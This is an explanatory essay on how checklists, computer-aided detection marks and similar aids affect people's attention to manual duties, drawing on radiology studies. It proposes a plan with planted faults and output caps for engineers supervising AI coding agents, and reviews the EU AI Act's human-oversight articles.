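When a task is automated, a checklist can remind people to make checks that doing the task by hand used to prompt. There is better evidence that such prompts lead people to act than that they lead people to look. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a surgical checklist that reduced complications and deaths. New observation charts also led ward nurses to record breathing rates far more often.

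Radiologists have gained less from checklists. In an early experiment by the Iowa group, radiologists who said aloud what they were looking at showed no satisfaction of search (an added nodule did not make them worse at detecting other abnormalities), perhaps because they were following an informal checklist. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, therefore gave a written checklist to 20 other radiologists reading the same 57 chest X-rays. These radiologists also showed no satisfaction of search, but they were less accurate overall at detecting the other abnormalities than those who had talked (area under the ROC curve of 0.68 compared with 0.75). The researchers concluded that the checklist was not worth recommending.

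That comparison doesn't show that the checklist did harm, because neither group read the images without any aid. In the Iowa group's 2007 experiment with nodule marks, which also used 57 chest X-rays, readers without a checklist scored 0.65 to 0.68. Talking may have helped, and the checklist may have made little difference. According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, 18 of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming.

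Radiologists also had to look away from the image to use the checklist. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) avoided this in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* by having 20 radiologists work through a checklist aloud. An added nodule still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities.

In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) had fourteen radiographers read five examinations with AI, then reread them with AI and a checklist. Eleven scored the same both times and three scored worse with the checklist, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen only examinations that the AI got right, so the checklist could not have helped anyone catch an AI error.

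### Changing when and how marks appear

If marks narrow a person's search, showing them later might prevent that. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a test in which 20 students searched mammograms for cancer, which was present in one in ten. In one session the marks appeared with the image, and in the other only after the student had searched and given an answer.

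| Cancers missed | Marks shown at once | Marks shown after a first look |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 29% | 21% |
| Cancers with a correct mark | 6% | 11% |

The delay helped most when the mark was in the wrong place. It did harm when the mark was right, possibly because students stuck to their first answer. It made no reliable difference when the image had a cancer but no mark. The second look added about half a second to the 1.25 seconds of the first. Making the marks optional worked less well. In another experiment, students asked for them on 34% of images and missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks always appeared, though they raised fewer false alarms.

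All of these cancers were of the kind the marks were meant to cover. Delaying nodule marks might also help a radiologist find a broken rib, by making them search the whole scan before the marks draw their attention. But Du-Crow's participants looked at less of the image when they knew marks would follow, so the benefit is uncertain.

Marks can also be graded, with a colour or number showing how suspicious each spot is. In three small experiments, untrained people searched slightly more accurately with graded marks than with all-or-nothing ones. None of these experiments included a target that the marks never covered. A graded score could even make radiologists worse at an adjacent duty if a low score for nodules reassures them about the whole scan. A label saying "nodules only" would be easy to add, but it also needs testing.

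A different approach is to show people where they haven't looked. Drew and Williams tested this in six experiments with 109 people (*Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*). The feedback improved accuracy in only one experiment, and the benefit disappeared when they repeated that experiment with more frequent targets.

### Giving the duty to another person or a machine

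An employer can move the adjacent duty to someone who has no machine to supervise, such as a member of platform staff who checks the train doors. This removes the competition for attention, but it means paying another person, whose own job may be dull. It also wastes any side benefit that remains, such as a train operator's view of the track.

Alternatively, two people can share the duty. If each independently misses 30% of faults, together they will miss only 9%. But they may miss the same ones, and Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which a second searcher tended to miss what the first had missed. In her review of the evidence, however, Kunar reports that pairs missed fewer rare cancers than people working alone, whether they sat together or apart. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes the gain from a second reading of mammograms as modest.

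Automating the adjacent duty can work well if the machine is good at it, as with the tool that found blood clots radiologists had missed on heart scans. The person must then monitor that machine too, and whatever remains manual becomes the next duty to protect. If software watched the track at Stratford, the operator would still have to check the doors and would have even less reason to look through the windscreen.

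### A plan for people who supervise AI agents

The following plan applies these measures to the engineers who look after a payment service. It is inferred from other fields, and no one appears to have tested it on people who supervise AI agents. The numbers are illustrative.

One measure is to **list the adjacent duties that stay manual**, which for these engineers are reviewing handwritten code, answering alarms and installing security patches. The list should state what counts as a miss, such as an alarm that nobody answers within five minutes. It should also include anything engineers used to notice only because they were writing the code themselves.

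**A company should measure how well each duty is done before it introduces agents.** Without this baseline, it can't tell neglect caused by agents from neglect that was already there. A company that already uses agents could compare randomly chosen weeks with and without them, although engineers may have changed their habits by then.

**Teams should plant test faults in the adjacent duties as well as in the agents' output.** Faults planted only in the agents' code would probably draw attention to that code. Like airport screeners, engineers should know that the tests exist but not where they are. The review software must remove each planted fault before the code can go live, and the reviewer must then look at the real change again.

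| Duty | Result before agents | Test | Result that triggers a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing handwritten code | 80% of planted faults caught | One planted fault per engineer per month | A fall of 10 points over a quarter |
| Answering alarms | 90% answered within five minutes | Existing alarm records | A fall of 3 points over 700 alarms |
| Installing security patches | Half installed within three days | Existing patch records | Half take more than six days |
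| Checking agents' code | None | One planted fault per engineer per month | Set after the first quarter |

**Cap the work that agents may submit.** The cap should depend on checking time. Suppose an engineer has *H* minutes a day for checks of every kind, her adjacent duties need *A* of them, and checking one of the agents' changes properly takes *t* minutes. The agents may then submit

(*H* − *A*)/*t*

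changes a day. With 240 minutes in all, 90 for adjacent duties and 25 per change, the cap is 6 a day, or 2.4 per hour of time set aside for checking agents. If the agents could produce 12, checking them all would take five hours, more than her whole allowance. The company therefore gives up half of what the agents could produce, which is the plan's largest cost. The cap also needs regular revision, because more code may cause more alarms and so increase *A*.

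**The company should decide in advance which result will trigger a change and what that change will be.** It might halve the cap until the score recovers, or give the duty to an engineer who runs no agents that week. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result when the agents are producing a lot of code.

The trigger for handwritten code, a fall of 10 points or more in the catch rate, would detect large drops more reliably than small ones. A team of 50 engineers would meet 150 planted faults in a quarter. If the baseline also came from 150 faults, the trigger would go off about 1.5% of the time when the true catch rate had not changed, and about 84% of the time when it had dropped from 80% to 65%. It would miss a true drop of 10 points about half the time. These figures treat the results as independent, although some engineers will be consistently better than others.

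Three planted faults per engineer are far too few to judge anyone individually. If the airport's figures applied here, the scores would have a reliability of about 0.06, so nearly all the differences between engineers would be due to chance. Managers should use the results to adjust the agents' workload, not to rank people.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Article 14). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and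 support, and must monitor how the systems operate (Article 26).

Neither article mentions the overseer's other duties. "Support" could include enough time to do them, but the Act doesn't say so, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight. A hospital could therefore give a radiologist everything needed to supervise a nodule detector and never check whether the radiologist still reported broken ribs. An agent that writes code for a payment page would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would cover the engineers in the plan.

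The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.
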